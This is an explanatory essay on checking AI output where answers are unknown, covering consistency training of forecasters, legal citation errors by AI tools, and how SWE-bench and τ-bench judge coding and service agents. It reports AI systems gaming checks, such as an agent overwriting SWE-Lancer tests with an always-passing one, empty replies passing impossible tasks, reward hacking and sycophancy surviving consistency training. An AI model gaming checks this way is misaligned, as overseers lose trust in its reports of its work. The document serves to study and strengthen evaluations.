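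Dragonevskiy's experiments show that a model can become consistent without becoming accurate. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned yes-or-no facts while a simulated trader penalised it for inconsistent probabilities. The profit a trader could guarantee by betting on a statement and its negation was typically 0.003, compared with 0.331 for a model that learned only the facts. But two of the four training runs failed. Some models gave everything a probability of 0.5, and others became confident and perfectly consistent without regard to the truth.

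Dragonevskiy then added a penalty for the squared error on statements whose truth was known. Eight of ten runs now met the study's standard for stability, and the profit from negations stayed near zero. Accuracy on new facts was 84.8 per cent, compared with 83.2 per cent without the consistency penalty, a difference well within the variation between runs. So training removed the contradictions without making the model measurably more accurate. With a larger 7-billion-parameter model, one run in four still collapsed to near-chance accuracy.

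Consistency training can also strengthen a fault that is already stable. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) gave models various bad habits and then applied seven training methods that reward agreement between a model's answers. The methods mostly reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes in how it is scored. They more often increased sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong arithmetic. Sycophancy fell in only 12 to 42 per cent of runs, depending on the method.

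Training a forecaster to pass consistency checks makes its consistency weaker evidence of accuracy when the answers are unknown. The correlations between consistency and accuracy come mostly from models that were not trained to pass these checks, and a model trained on them could pass while remaining just as wrong. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary write new checks that the forecaster is likely to fail, much as the genetic algorithm searched for chess positions that Leela would misjudge.

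## Legal research: a citation is easy to look up, a legal argument is not

Much of what a legal memo states is already on public record, unlike the outcome of a forecast for 2035. A database can show whether a cited decision exists, but lawyers have to judge whether it helps the client, and competent lawyers may disagree.

Suppose a client has bought a shop in California and wants to open a grocery there, but the deed contains a covenant (a binding promise about the use of land) that forbids it. A lawyer asks a language model whether a court would enforce the covenant. The model writes a memo concluding that a court probably would not, and the memo contains five errors. *Doo v. Packwood* is a real California decision from 1968. The other case names are made up for the example.

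| Check | Error in the memo | What decides it | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | No court ever decided *Harmon v. Vela* | A database of decisions | Anyone, free of charge |
| Is the quotation accurate? | The memo drops the word "only" from a sentence in *Lindell v. Marsh* | The text of the decision | Anyone who can get the text |
| Is the case still good law? | A higher court has overruled *Ostrow v. Pine* | A citator, which records how later decisions treated a case | Mostly lawyers with a paid subscription |
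| Does the case support the proposition? | The memo says that *Doo v. Packwood* found a similar covenant unenforceable, but the court held the opposite | A careful reading of the decision | Someone with legal training |
| Is a contrary authority missing? | The memo omits *Keller v. Dunn*, a recent decision enforcing such a covenant | A new search, and judgment about what matters | A lawyer who knows the field |

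The checks take more work from top to bottom. For the first, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free service that compares citations with more than 18 million in CourtListener, a public database. A citation the service cannot find may still be real, because no database is complete.

The lookup has to compare the name as well as the reference number. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of a citation to "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". There is a case at that volume and page, but it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

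A text search can check a quotation. If *Lindell* says that a court "may refuse enforcement only if the covenant has lost its purpose" and the memo's quotation omits "only", a search for the memo's version finds nothing. Scanning errors and permitted changes, such as a capital letter in square brackets, can also make the search miss an accurate quotation.

Citators raise false alarms too. A red flag on Westlaw, one of the two main American legal databases, means a case is no longer good law on at least one point, which may not be the point the memo relies on. Citators also miss errors. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes an answer about abortion law that cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which had a positive citator mark. The answer relied on that case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had since overruled.

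Somebody has to read the decision to find the error about *Doo*. The trial court had found the covenant unenforceable, and the appeal court reversed that finding. A reader who stops at the description of the trial will get the result wrong. The omission of *Keller* is even harder to find, because the memo doesn't mention the case and so gives the reader nothing to look up.

### Asking twice and looking for contradictions

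In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) measured how often models get case law wrong, including on questions that have no answer key. They drew 5,000 decisions from each of the three levels of US federal courts and put 14 kinds of question to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2.

Nine kinds of question had recorded answers, such as which court decided a case or who wrote the opinion. On these, the share of wrong answers ranged from 58 per cent for GPT-4 to 88 per cent for Llama 2. The models did worse on lower-court cases and less prominent ones. When Dahl and colleagues asked whether two Supreme Court decisions agreed, the models did little better than chance. The models also tended to answer "yes" when asked whether a case existed, even if it was fake, so asking a chatbot was no substitute for looking the case up.

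The other five kinds of question had no recorded answers. One asked for a case's central holding, the legal rule that later courts take from it. For these, Dahl and colleagues used a test that needs no reference:

1. They asked the model the same question twice, at temperature 1, so that its answers could vary.
2. GPT-4 compared the two answers and judged whether they contradicted each other.
3. They counted each contradiction as a hallucination, because two contradictory answers cannot both be right.

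If a model generates one answer in which *Doo* upheld the covenant and another in which it struck the covenant down, the test exposes an error without anyone reading the decision. SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy treat consistent answers as more likely to be true. Dahl and colleagues did not want to assume that consistency made answers more likely to be true in law, so they drew no conclusion from answers that agreed. They labelled some pairs of answers by hand and found GPT-4 about as reliable as people at spotting contradictions.

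The models contradicted themselves on at least 59 per cent of questions about a case's core legal issue and at least 63 per cent of those about its holding. Dahl and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because the test misses wrong answers that a model repeats. For example, GPT-4 tended to say that litigation had ended with the Supreme Court's decision, although many such cases go back to a lower court. It gave this answer consistently, so the test recorded few errors.

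A contradiction on a question proves that at least one of its two answers is wrong. Contradictions on 63 of 100 questions therefore prove that at least 63 of the 200 answers are wrong, or 31.5 per cent. The true share was probably much higher. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of the holdings from this study by hand and confirmed only 42 as correct. If those 300 were typical, about 86 per cent of the holdings were wrong.

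### Real cases that do not support the claim

Dahl and colleagues tested models that answered from memory. By then, legal publishers were selling tools that search a legal database and give the model the documents they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh and colleagues tested LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI.

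The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not pick questions to suit the results. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation. Seventy concerned a particular court or a change in the law, 30 asked for simple facts about a case, and 22 contained a false premise.

People with legal expertise graded every response by hand. They first decided whether it was correct, incorrect or a refusal. If it was correct, they also checked its sources:

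- A **grounded** response cites sources that support its main statements.
- An **ungrounded** response gives no source for them.
- A **misgrounded** response cites a source that does not support them.

For example, the claim that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is correct. A response that cites *Obergefell v. Hodges* for it is grounded, but one that cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is misgrounded. Magesh and colleagues counted a response as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or ungrounded.

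Another grader regraded 48 of the responses without seeing the first grades and agreed on 85.4 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77. This is good for legal work, but two trained readers following the same written rules still disagreed on about one response in seven.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
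|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column matters to someone who has just received an answer. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated no more often than Lexis+ AI overall, but only because it so often failed to give a complete answer. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a database. The questions were deliberately hard, so these error rates don't represent everyday use.

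The tools seldom made up a case and far more often misreported a real one. Westlaw's tool, for example, made the error about *Doo* in the memo above, and it also treated a company's statement about its own policy as the court's ruling. Citations to misreported cases pass the existence check and often the citator check, so Magesh and colleagues consider them potentially more dangerous than invented ones. LexisNexis's claim was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents.

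Reasoning errors contributed to 61 per cent of Westlaw's hallucinations, often when the tool found a relevant document but misread it. In those cases, the lawyer can follow the link to the text that disproves the answer. Westlaw's tool also sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the product was suppressing citations to red-flagged decisions, which would leave readers without a link when they most need one.

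### The tools in 2026

The publishers have changed their products since 2024, so the rates in the table do not apply to the current versions. More recent evaluations cover general models, automatic citation checkers and whole legal tasks.

Liu and colleagues gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight successive default models in the free version of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25 per cent of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were invented or had mismatched names. The share fell to 1.23 per cent for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also wrote more citations per document and chose less famous cases, which gave readers more to check.

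The same team tested whether AI could do the checking. They took excerpts from briefs filed before 2022, inserted five kinds of error into half of them, and added the 300 holdings from Dahl and colleagues' study. The best checker, an agent running GPT-5 with access to legal databases, caught 84.4 per cent of the errors. It caught 95.2 per cent of altered quotations and 83.2 per cent of misrepresented holdings, but only 52.8 per cent of wrong page numbers, partly because free sources often lack page numbers.

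The agent also raised many false alarms. Its F₁ score, which combines the share of errors caught (R) with the share of alarms that are right (P), was 55.0 per cent. Solving F₁ = 2PR / (P + R) for P gives

P = F₁R / (2R − F₁) = (0.55 × 0.844) / (1.688 − 0.55) ≈ 0.41,

so about six in ten alarms were false. About a quarter of the citations in the test contained an error. In a brief with fewer errors, an even larger share of the alarms would be false. Outside the test, however, the agent found several genuine citation errors in briefs that lawyers had submitted to state supreme courts before language models were available.

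Evaluations of whole tasks give the lowest scores. The legal AI company Harvey released its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026 to test the kind of work a firm would delegate to a junior lawyer. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports scores under an "all-pass" standard, by which a piece of work passes only if it meets every criterion for the task. On 19 November 2026, the best model on Vals AI's version of the benchmark passed about 27 per cent of tasks.

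A model could get that score even if much less than 73 per cent of what it wrote was wrong. Suppose a task has 50 criteria and a model meets each one independently with a probability of 97.5 per cent. It will meet all 50, and so pass, in only 0.975⁵⁰, or about 28 per cent, of such tasks. But a lawyer who receives the work does not know which criterion it failed, and so may have to check all 50.

Hicks reports that, in Harvey's research, even the strongest models sometimes wrote briefs that conceded points the client did not need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A citator can find the set-aside decisions, but finding the needless concessions and dropped arguments takes a lawyer who knows the case.

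### Why invented cases still reach courts

Checking that a cited case exists takes about a minute, yet courts keep finding invented cases. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court has found or implied that someone relied on AI-invented material. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that it had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. According to Hicks, most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

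The numbers fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth. Charlotin credits the decline mainly to better models and tools, and does not consider the total large. The recent figures may still rise as more decisions are found. The database also includes only errors that courts notice, and courts are more likely to notice a case that does not exist than a real one that a brief misdescribes.

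The best-known entry in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. In 2023 the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research because their subscription gave them little access to federal decisions. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the cases, the claimant's lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge Kevin Castel found that the claimant's lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm.

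The copies could not verify the citations because both came from ChatGPT. A model that has invented a case can also invent matching text for it. The lawyers needed an independent source, such as a court's own records.

Many lawyers in the early cases did not know they needed to check. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that they repeatedly told courts they were unaware that AI could fabricate information, or had thought the tool was equivalent to a legal database. That excuse is now less convincing, but people can now use AI without choosing to. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report about a senior English prosecutor who cited an invented case. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI answer generated during an internet search.

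Other lawyers have blamed lack of time. A lawyer who files an unchecked brief saves that time, but the opposing side and the judge's staff have to search for nonexistent cases. Proving that a case does not exist can take longer than finding a real one, because the searcher has to rule out a misprint and an incomplete database.

People without lawyers are the least equipped to check AI legal answers. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analysed 153 Reddit accounts of people using AI for legal problems. A minority compared several models, which can expose some errors but not the ones the models share. Most accounts mentioned no check, though some writers may have checked without saying so.

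### The verification-value paradox

The existence check would have prevented the penalty in *Mata*, but it would not have made the brief reliable. A lawyer's duties of honesty to the court and competence to the client cover everything in a filing. Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that the checking these duties require may use up the time that AI saves. An AI tool's net value is the gain in efficiency minus the effort of manually verifying its output. Yuvaraj hypothesizes that this effort grows with the efficiency gain, so the net value to lawyers is often negligible.

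Yuvaraj argues that AI output needs checking because AI models have no reliable connection to the facts and do not show how they reached an answer. Lawyers have to do the checking themselves because they may not pass on unchecked statements. Yuvaraj thinks automatic checkers do not remove this work, since they may have the same faults. A year earlier, Magesh and colleagues had described the same dilemma, in which lawyers either verify every proposition and citation or risk neglecting their duties.

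The time a model saves depends on what the lawyer would have done without it. As an invented example, suppose the covenant memo needs 12 cases. Working by hand, the lawyer spends three hours searching and writing and three hours reading the cases, a total of 360 minutes. With a model, the lawyer spends 3 minutes per case checking its existence, quotations and citator record (36 minutes), reads all 12 cases (180 minutes) and searches for contrary authority (60 minutes). This takes 276 minutes, which is 84 minutes, or 23 per cent, less than working by hand.

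A finished memo takes longer than five minutes, but using AI still saves appreciable time because most of the checking is reading that a careful lawyer would have done anyway. That time saving disappears if the checks reveal errors that take another 84 minutes to fix.

Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that lawyers use AI for parts of a file even when it is no good for legal research, and that Yuvaraj offers no new empirical evidence for the paradox. The other side lacks measurements too. Magesh and colleagues quote a report on law firms' trials of AI, which found that the need to verify made any efficiency gains "difficult to measure". Liu and colleagues counted their agent's steps, an average of 15.3 per excerpt, but did not measure how long a lawyer would need.

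Lawyers can reduce the work of checking by matching it to the risk. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) describes verification as light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work. A lawyer might skim an AI-written list of dates for internal use but read every case cited in a brief. This is consistent with Yuvaraj's argument, which applies most strongly to important output. The disagreement is about how much of a lawyer's work is unimportant enough to skim.

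The American Bar Association's Opinion 512 allows less verification if earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on a tool. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) replies that lawyers seldom have such evidence. A tool may quote accurately but overstate what a case decided, so a lawyer who has tested only its quotations will trust it too much. Models also change, sometimes under the same name, so an old test may no longer apply.

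Better links to sources save time more predictably. If each sentence in the memo links to the paragraph it relies on, the lawyer can compare the two without searching through a 40-page decision. The linked paragraph may still mislead, as the trial court's finding in *Doo* would, so the lawyer also needs to see who is speaking and how the case ended. Links also can't help the lawyer find a case the memo leaves out, such as *Keller*.

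Review is quickest when the answer and the evidence fit on one screen. A lawyer can check in seconds the end date of a lease against the clause that sets it. But to check that nothing else in the lease changes that date, the lawyer has to read the whole document, which is the task they wanted to delegate.

### Checking the argument itself

Some partial oracles can test more than citations, because law has structural rules that hold in every correct memo. For example, a state court cannot reverse the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law. Westlaw's tool once reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had done so, and a property check based on this rule would have flagged the answer before anyone read either case. A program could also reject a memo in which a decision from 1968 overrules one from 1990.

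Metamorphic relations work where lawyers agree on how a change in the facts should affect the result, even if they disagree about the result itself. In the covenant dispute, adding that a grocery had already traded in the shop for ten years without complaint should not make enforcement more likely. As with the relations drawn from tax statutes and the bail experiment, someone has to decide which facts matter in law.

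A more useful change is to ask for a second memo on behalf of the neighbour who wants to enforce the covenant. The arguments should differ, but the same decisions are binding on both parties, so both memos should deal with them. If the neighbour's memo relies on *Keller v. Dunn*, the lawyer has found the case that the client's memo left out. The same comparison works between two research tools. A computer can compare their lists of cases exactly, and the lawyer has to read only the cases that are on one list but not the other.

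Comparing the conclusions is much less informative. If one model predicts that the covenant will fail and another that it will stand, both may have given a defensible reading, as two competent lawyers might. If they agree, they may share a mistake. For example, both could treat the trial court's finding in *Doo* as the final result. On the Colombian legal questions, models that answered wrongly usually chose the same wrong option.

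*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes a stricter method, borrowed from mathematics. A model writes a legal argument in a formal language, and a program rejects it unless every step follows. The paper acknowledges that legal questions, unlike most mathematical ones, often have competing interpretations. For the covenant, the program could confirm that a court should refuse enforcement if the neighbourhood has changed so much that the promise no longer serves its purpose, but it could not determine whether two new supermarkets on the same street amount to such a change.

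## Coding and service agents: test suites, end states and action logs

A computer can easily check the work of agents that write software or handle customer requests, once someone has decided which tests a correct program must pass or what a customer's account should contain. It can run the program on those tests, or compare the account before and after the agent has worked on it.

### How SWE-bench accepts a patch

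SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a widely used test of coding agents. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, a report of a bug or a request for a feature, that the project's developers have already resolved. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It must write a patch, a set of edits that resolves the issue, without seeing the tests that will decide whether the patch counts as correct:

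- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and must pass once the patch is in place. They check that the patch fixes the issue.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass on the old code and must still pass afterwards. They check that the patch has not broken anything else.

SWE-bench accepts a patch only if it passes every test in both groups. The tests are a partial oracle because they cover only the cases the developers thought of.

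One task is to make a function in the plotting library seaborn handle missing values. The function fits a curve to pairs of x and y values, and the original test uses data with gaps in both columns. An IBM agent wrote a patch that removes the gaps from each column separately, then stops with an error if the columns have different lengths. The patch passed the test. But if x is (1, missing, 3, 4) and y is (2, 5, 6, 8), the patched function is left with three x values and four y values, so it stops. It should drop the second pair and fit a curve to the other three.

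### Adding tests and comparing patches

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) exposed this fault by having GPT-4o write extra tests, for an average of $1.60 per task. They ran each new test on the agent's patch and on the developers' patch. If the results differed, two of the researchers read the test and both patches to decide whether the original tests had been too weak.

They applied the method to two subsets of SWE-bench, Lite (300 tasks) and Verified (500 tasks that professional developers had screened for fairness). They found 36 tasks with inadequate tests. On those tasks, 170 of the 599 accepted patches in Lite (28.4 per cent) and 92 of the 584 in Verified (15.7 per cent) were wrong.

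These shares apply only to the weakly tested tasks, so the effect on overall scores was much smaller. Yu and colleagues also repaired the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs, which had misread many test names and let through more wrong patches. After both corrections, the leading agent's score on Verified fell from 55.0 to 53.6 per cent, tying it with the runner-up.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined all 877 patches that SWE-bench Verified had accepted from three agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 68 of the patches (7.8 per cent) failed a test that the developers' patch passed.

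They then compared each agent's patch with the developers' patch by differential testing. Their tool, PatchDiff, works in three steps:

1. It runs the existing tests and records which functions lead to the code that either patch changed.
2. It gives a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for a test of one of those functions that passes with one patch and fails with the other.
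3. It runs each such test 20 times with each patch. It keeps the test only if one patch passes every time and the other fails at least once.

PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6 per cent). Targeting the changed code was important. On a subset of 133 patches, PatchDiff found differences for 56, while two general-purpose test generators found none.

One difference came from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. In a certain mode, SymPy refused to create the point (1, 2) because it wrongly detected imaginary coordinates. The developers corrected the detection, but the agent's patch switched it off in that mode. Both patches allow the point (1, 2), but when PatchDiff's test tries to create a point with an imaginary coordinate, the developers' version rejects it and the agent's version accepts it.

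A difference in behaviour does not always mean the agent's patch is wrong. Wang and colleagues read 77 of the 260 patches closely and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. Counting only the clear errors, they estimate that about 11 per cent of all accepted patches were wrong. If the undecided patches were wrong too, the share would be about 30 per cent.

The undecided cases show the limits of using the developers' patch as a pseudo-oracle. The patch shows what the developers chose to do on a given input, but the issue may not have required that choice. When C compilers disagree, people can settle many of the disagreements by consulting the written C standard, whereas an issue may be only a few sentences long.

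### Tests that reject correct patches

SWE-bench's tests also reject some correct fixes. Developers wrote the tests to check their own fixes, so some tests depend on details that aren't in the issue. OpenAI, which created the Verified selection, explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) why it stopped reporting scores on that selection.

At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the tasks. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required the fix to be written in a particular way. For example, one test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things that were not requested in the issue. For example,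 one fix had resolved three issues, but the task described only one of them. Another 5.1 per cent had other faults.

The 138 tasks were among the hardest, so the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark is probably lower. But the 59.4 per cent found faulty still amounts to 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of all 500. If no patch based on the issue alone could pass those 82, the highest attainable score would be about 84 per cent, compared with the 80.9 per cent the best models had already reached.

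A model can pass a task, even a faulty one, because it saw the answer in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not clearly require. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the parameter had been added around version 4.1 of Django, the software concerned. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the developers' fix or the exact wording of the issue for some tasks.

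OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others let incomplete fixes pass. Engineers classed 249 tasks as broken, while a separate review that relied mainly on AI agents found 200.

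### Would the project accept the patch?

Passing the tests is only one condition for using a patch in a real project. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with human code reviewers' decisions.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 issues from two large projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests in 38 per cent of its attempts. METR's researchers then read 15 of the patches, including 4 that had passed, and judged that none was ready to use. The 4 passing patches all lacked adequate tests, and 3 had inadequate documentation. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each one. The original developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per issue, so about a third of the work remained even when the agent passed the tests.

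METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a larger study with better-qualified reviewers. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed SWE-bench's tests. They also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had accepted. They were not told who had written each patch.

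The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted would score 50 per cent. The adjusted scores were still about 24 percentage points below the models' test scores. Maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

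Some of these rejections were for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests were not designed to measure. Others were for breaking other code or failing to resolve the issue, which the tests should have caught. The agents had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

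Maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue for which the tests had rejected a valid patch. This need not conflict with OpenAI's audit, which counted tasks whose tests could reject a correct patch, whereas METR counted rejected patches that were in fact correct. An agent that fails a badly tested task may also have misunderstood the issue. METR's sample was also small and came from three of the 12 projects.

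### Can an agent write its own tests?

UTBoost and PatchDiff both need to compare against the developers' patch, which an unresolved issue does not have. An agent can write tests for its own patch, but their value depends on where the agent gets the expected results.

Suppose a shop gives a 10 per cent discount on orders of $100 or more, but its program applies the discount only to orders above $100. An agent that works from the code may write a test that expects an order of exactly $100 to cost $100. The program passes, and correcting the mistake would make the test fail. Such tests can detect later changes in the program's behaviour, but not errors that are already there. An agent that works from the shop's written rule will expect $90 and find the mistake.

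Language models can write checks from a written requirement without seeing the program, but their accuracy varies widely between models and between bugs. If the same agent writes both the program and the tests, it may misread the requirement the same way both times, much as separate coding agents made the same geometric mistake in the Launch Interceptor experiment.

In property-based testing, a program generates many inputs and searches for one whose output violates a required property. One such property is that compressing a file and then decompressing it returns the original file.

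In 2025 Muhammad Maaz and colleagues had an agent do this for 100 popular Python packages. The agent inferred properties from the code and documentation, tested them and wrote bug reports. The researchers read a sample of the reports and judged 56 per cent valid, and 32 per cent both valid and worth sending to the maintainers. The other 44 per cent were false alarms, which can arise when the agent infers a property the developers never promised. They then ranked the reports, and 86 per cent of the top 21 were valid. One bug was in the numerical library NumPy, where a function that should return only positive random numbers sometimes returned negative ones.

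### Agents that change records

A customer-service agent's actions change a company's database rather than produce a program to test. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) used the final state of the database to check agents working for an invented airline and an invented online shop.

A language model plays the customer, following hidden instructions. The agent talks to this customer, reads and changes records using software tools, and has to follow the company's written policy. At the end, a program compares the database with the expected one. It also checks that the agent's messages contain any information the customer needed. The score is

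r = r_action × r_output,

where each factor is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so the agent must pass both checks.

In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only one of these is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money and wants to know both amounts. The expected database shows only the return, and the agent's messages must include 54.04 and 41.64. The agent may ask questions in any order and look up any record, because lookups do not change the database.

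This comparison works only if each task has one correct outcome. If the instructions do not say how the customer wants to pay, the simulated customer may choose a different card each time, so the final databases will differ. Yao and colleagues therefore ran trial conversations and rewrote the instructions until they found no ambiguity.

They also measured how reliably an agent repeats a success. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials of a task, the estimated chance that k trials would all succeed is

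C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 trials has a 75 per cent chance of succeeding once, but only 15/70, or 21 per cent, of succeeding four times in a row. Averaged over the shop's tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 61 per cent of the time in one trial and about 25 per cent of the time in all of eight. If it had an independent 61 per cent chance on every task, the second figure would be only 2 per cent. It must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

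### An agent that did nothing

Some of τ-bench's tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer may ask to change a ticket that the airline's rules do not allow anyone to change. The agent should refuse, so the expected database is identical to the original.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, pointed out that an agent can pass these tasks by doing nothing. Such tasks made up 38 per cent of the airline tasks and 6 per cent of the shop tasks. An agent that returned only empty replies therefore scored 38 per cent on the airline tasks, while an agent running GPT-4o scored 35 per cent. On a few other tasks, the check looked for text copied from the database, so an agent could pass by printing the whole database.

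The paper's Agentic Benchmark Checklist has three rules for comparing end states:

- The expected states should include every outcome that a successful agent could reach.
- The comparison should cover records that the agent was supposed to leave alone.
- The required changes should be complex enough that a trivial action cannot produce them.

Zhu and colleagues applied the full checklist to ten benchmarks and found that seven had faults in how they judged results. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the tests with one that always passes and score 100 per cent without doing any of the work. Training an agent against a check with such gaps makes a pass weaker evidence that the work is correct, because wrong work that passes earns the same reward as correct work.

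A tester can catch an agent that does nothing by also requiring it to look up the ticket and tell the customer why the change is impossible. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a later version of the benchmark, allows for such requirements through separate checks for the database, the information given to the customer, the actions the agent had to take, and conditions written in ordinary language.

Others found mistakes in the expected results. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* keeps only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks. The rest had problems such as wrong passenger details, ambiguous instructions, or expected databases that broke the airline's policy, for instance by including a cancellation it did not allow. *𝜏³-Bench*, from Sierra, the company that created the original, corrects wrong expected actions, removes ambiguities and tightens the criteria. Many of the corrections came from outside audits, especially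 one by Amazon.

Even after these repairs, the benchmark still contains unsolvable tasks and tasks without a single fixed answer, according to *J-tau* (2026), which introduces a Japanese version. New tasks have similar problems. A manual review of all 580 tasks in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on emotional customers, found 101 that needed correction.

Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, measured how often such checks reach the wrong verdict. Three experts read the full records of agents' attempts at 496 tasks from four benchmarks, including τ²-Bench. They disagreed with the benchmark's verdict on 92 tasks, or 18.5 per cent. Some checks rejected agents that had completed the task in another valid way, and others passed agents that had not completed it. The reading took about 10.8 minutes per task, which may be longer than processing a simple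 refund.

### One refund, four checks

No single check catches every mistake that a service agent can make. Suppose Ana bought a lamp for $40 and a clock for $25, and paid $5 for delivery. She asks the shop for a refund on the lamp. The shop's policy allows a refund of the lamp's price to the original card, but not of the delivery charge. The agent must confirm her identity before paying. The action log shows what it did:

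1. It looked up the order.
2. It refunded $40 to the original card.
3. It asked for Ana's postcode and matched it with her account.
4. It marked the lamp as returned.

The agent paid before it knew who was asking. A property check on the log finds this error. For every customer c and step j, the rule is

refund to c at step j ⇒ identity of c confirmed at some step i < j.

A program can apply this rule to every refund without knowing the right amount. The log has to come from the tools, because the agent could falsely state that it confirmed the customer's identity. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their database comparison misses errors of this kind, such as processing a return without first getting the customer's agreement. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore uses τ-bench's policy rules to measure whether agents respect constraints, in addition to checking the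 final database.

Actions that change records deserve the most attention. According to *SABER* (2025), each additional departure from the expected number of such actions cut the odds of success by 55 to 92 per cent on airline tasks and by 87 to 96 per cent on shop tasks. This result follows partly from how τ-bench defines success, since only these actions can change the database.

The end-state check compares the shop's database with the expected one, in which Ana has received $40, the lamp is marked as returned, and the clock is unchanged. The agent confirmed Ana's identity too late, but it passes because the database does not show this. The check would have caught a refund of $45 or a return of the clock. But someone has to work out the expected database first, which is seldom practical for thousands of real requests.

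A metamorphic relation does not need an expected database. The tester resets the shop's records and makes the same request in other words, such as "The lamp doesn't suit my room. Can I get the money back on my card?" If S(x) is the final database after request x, the relation is

x₂ has the same meaning as x₁ ⇒ S(x₁) = S(x₂).

A refund of $40 after one wording and $65 after the other violates it. The comparison must ignore details that differ between correct runs, such as times and reference numbers. The new wording must also leave no choices open. If it omits "on my card", the agent might reasonably offer store credit, and the difference would be a false alarm.

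τ-bench's repeated trials come close to this test, because the simulated customer words the same request differently each time. However, they compare each result with the expected database instead of comparing the results with each other. A customer's mood is another detail that should not affect the refund. The tasks in *τ-Emotion-Bench* could serve as follow-up inputs if a tester paired each one with a calm version of the same request.

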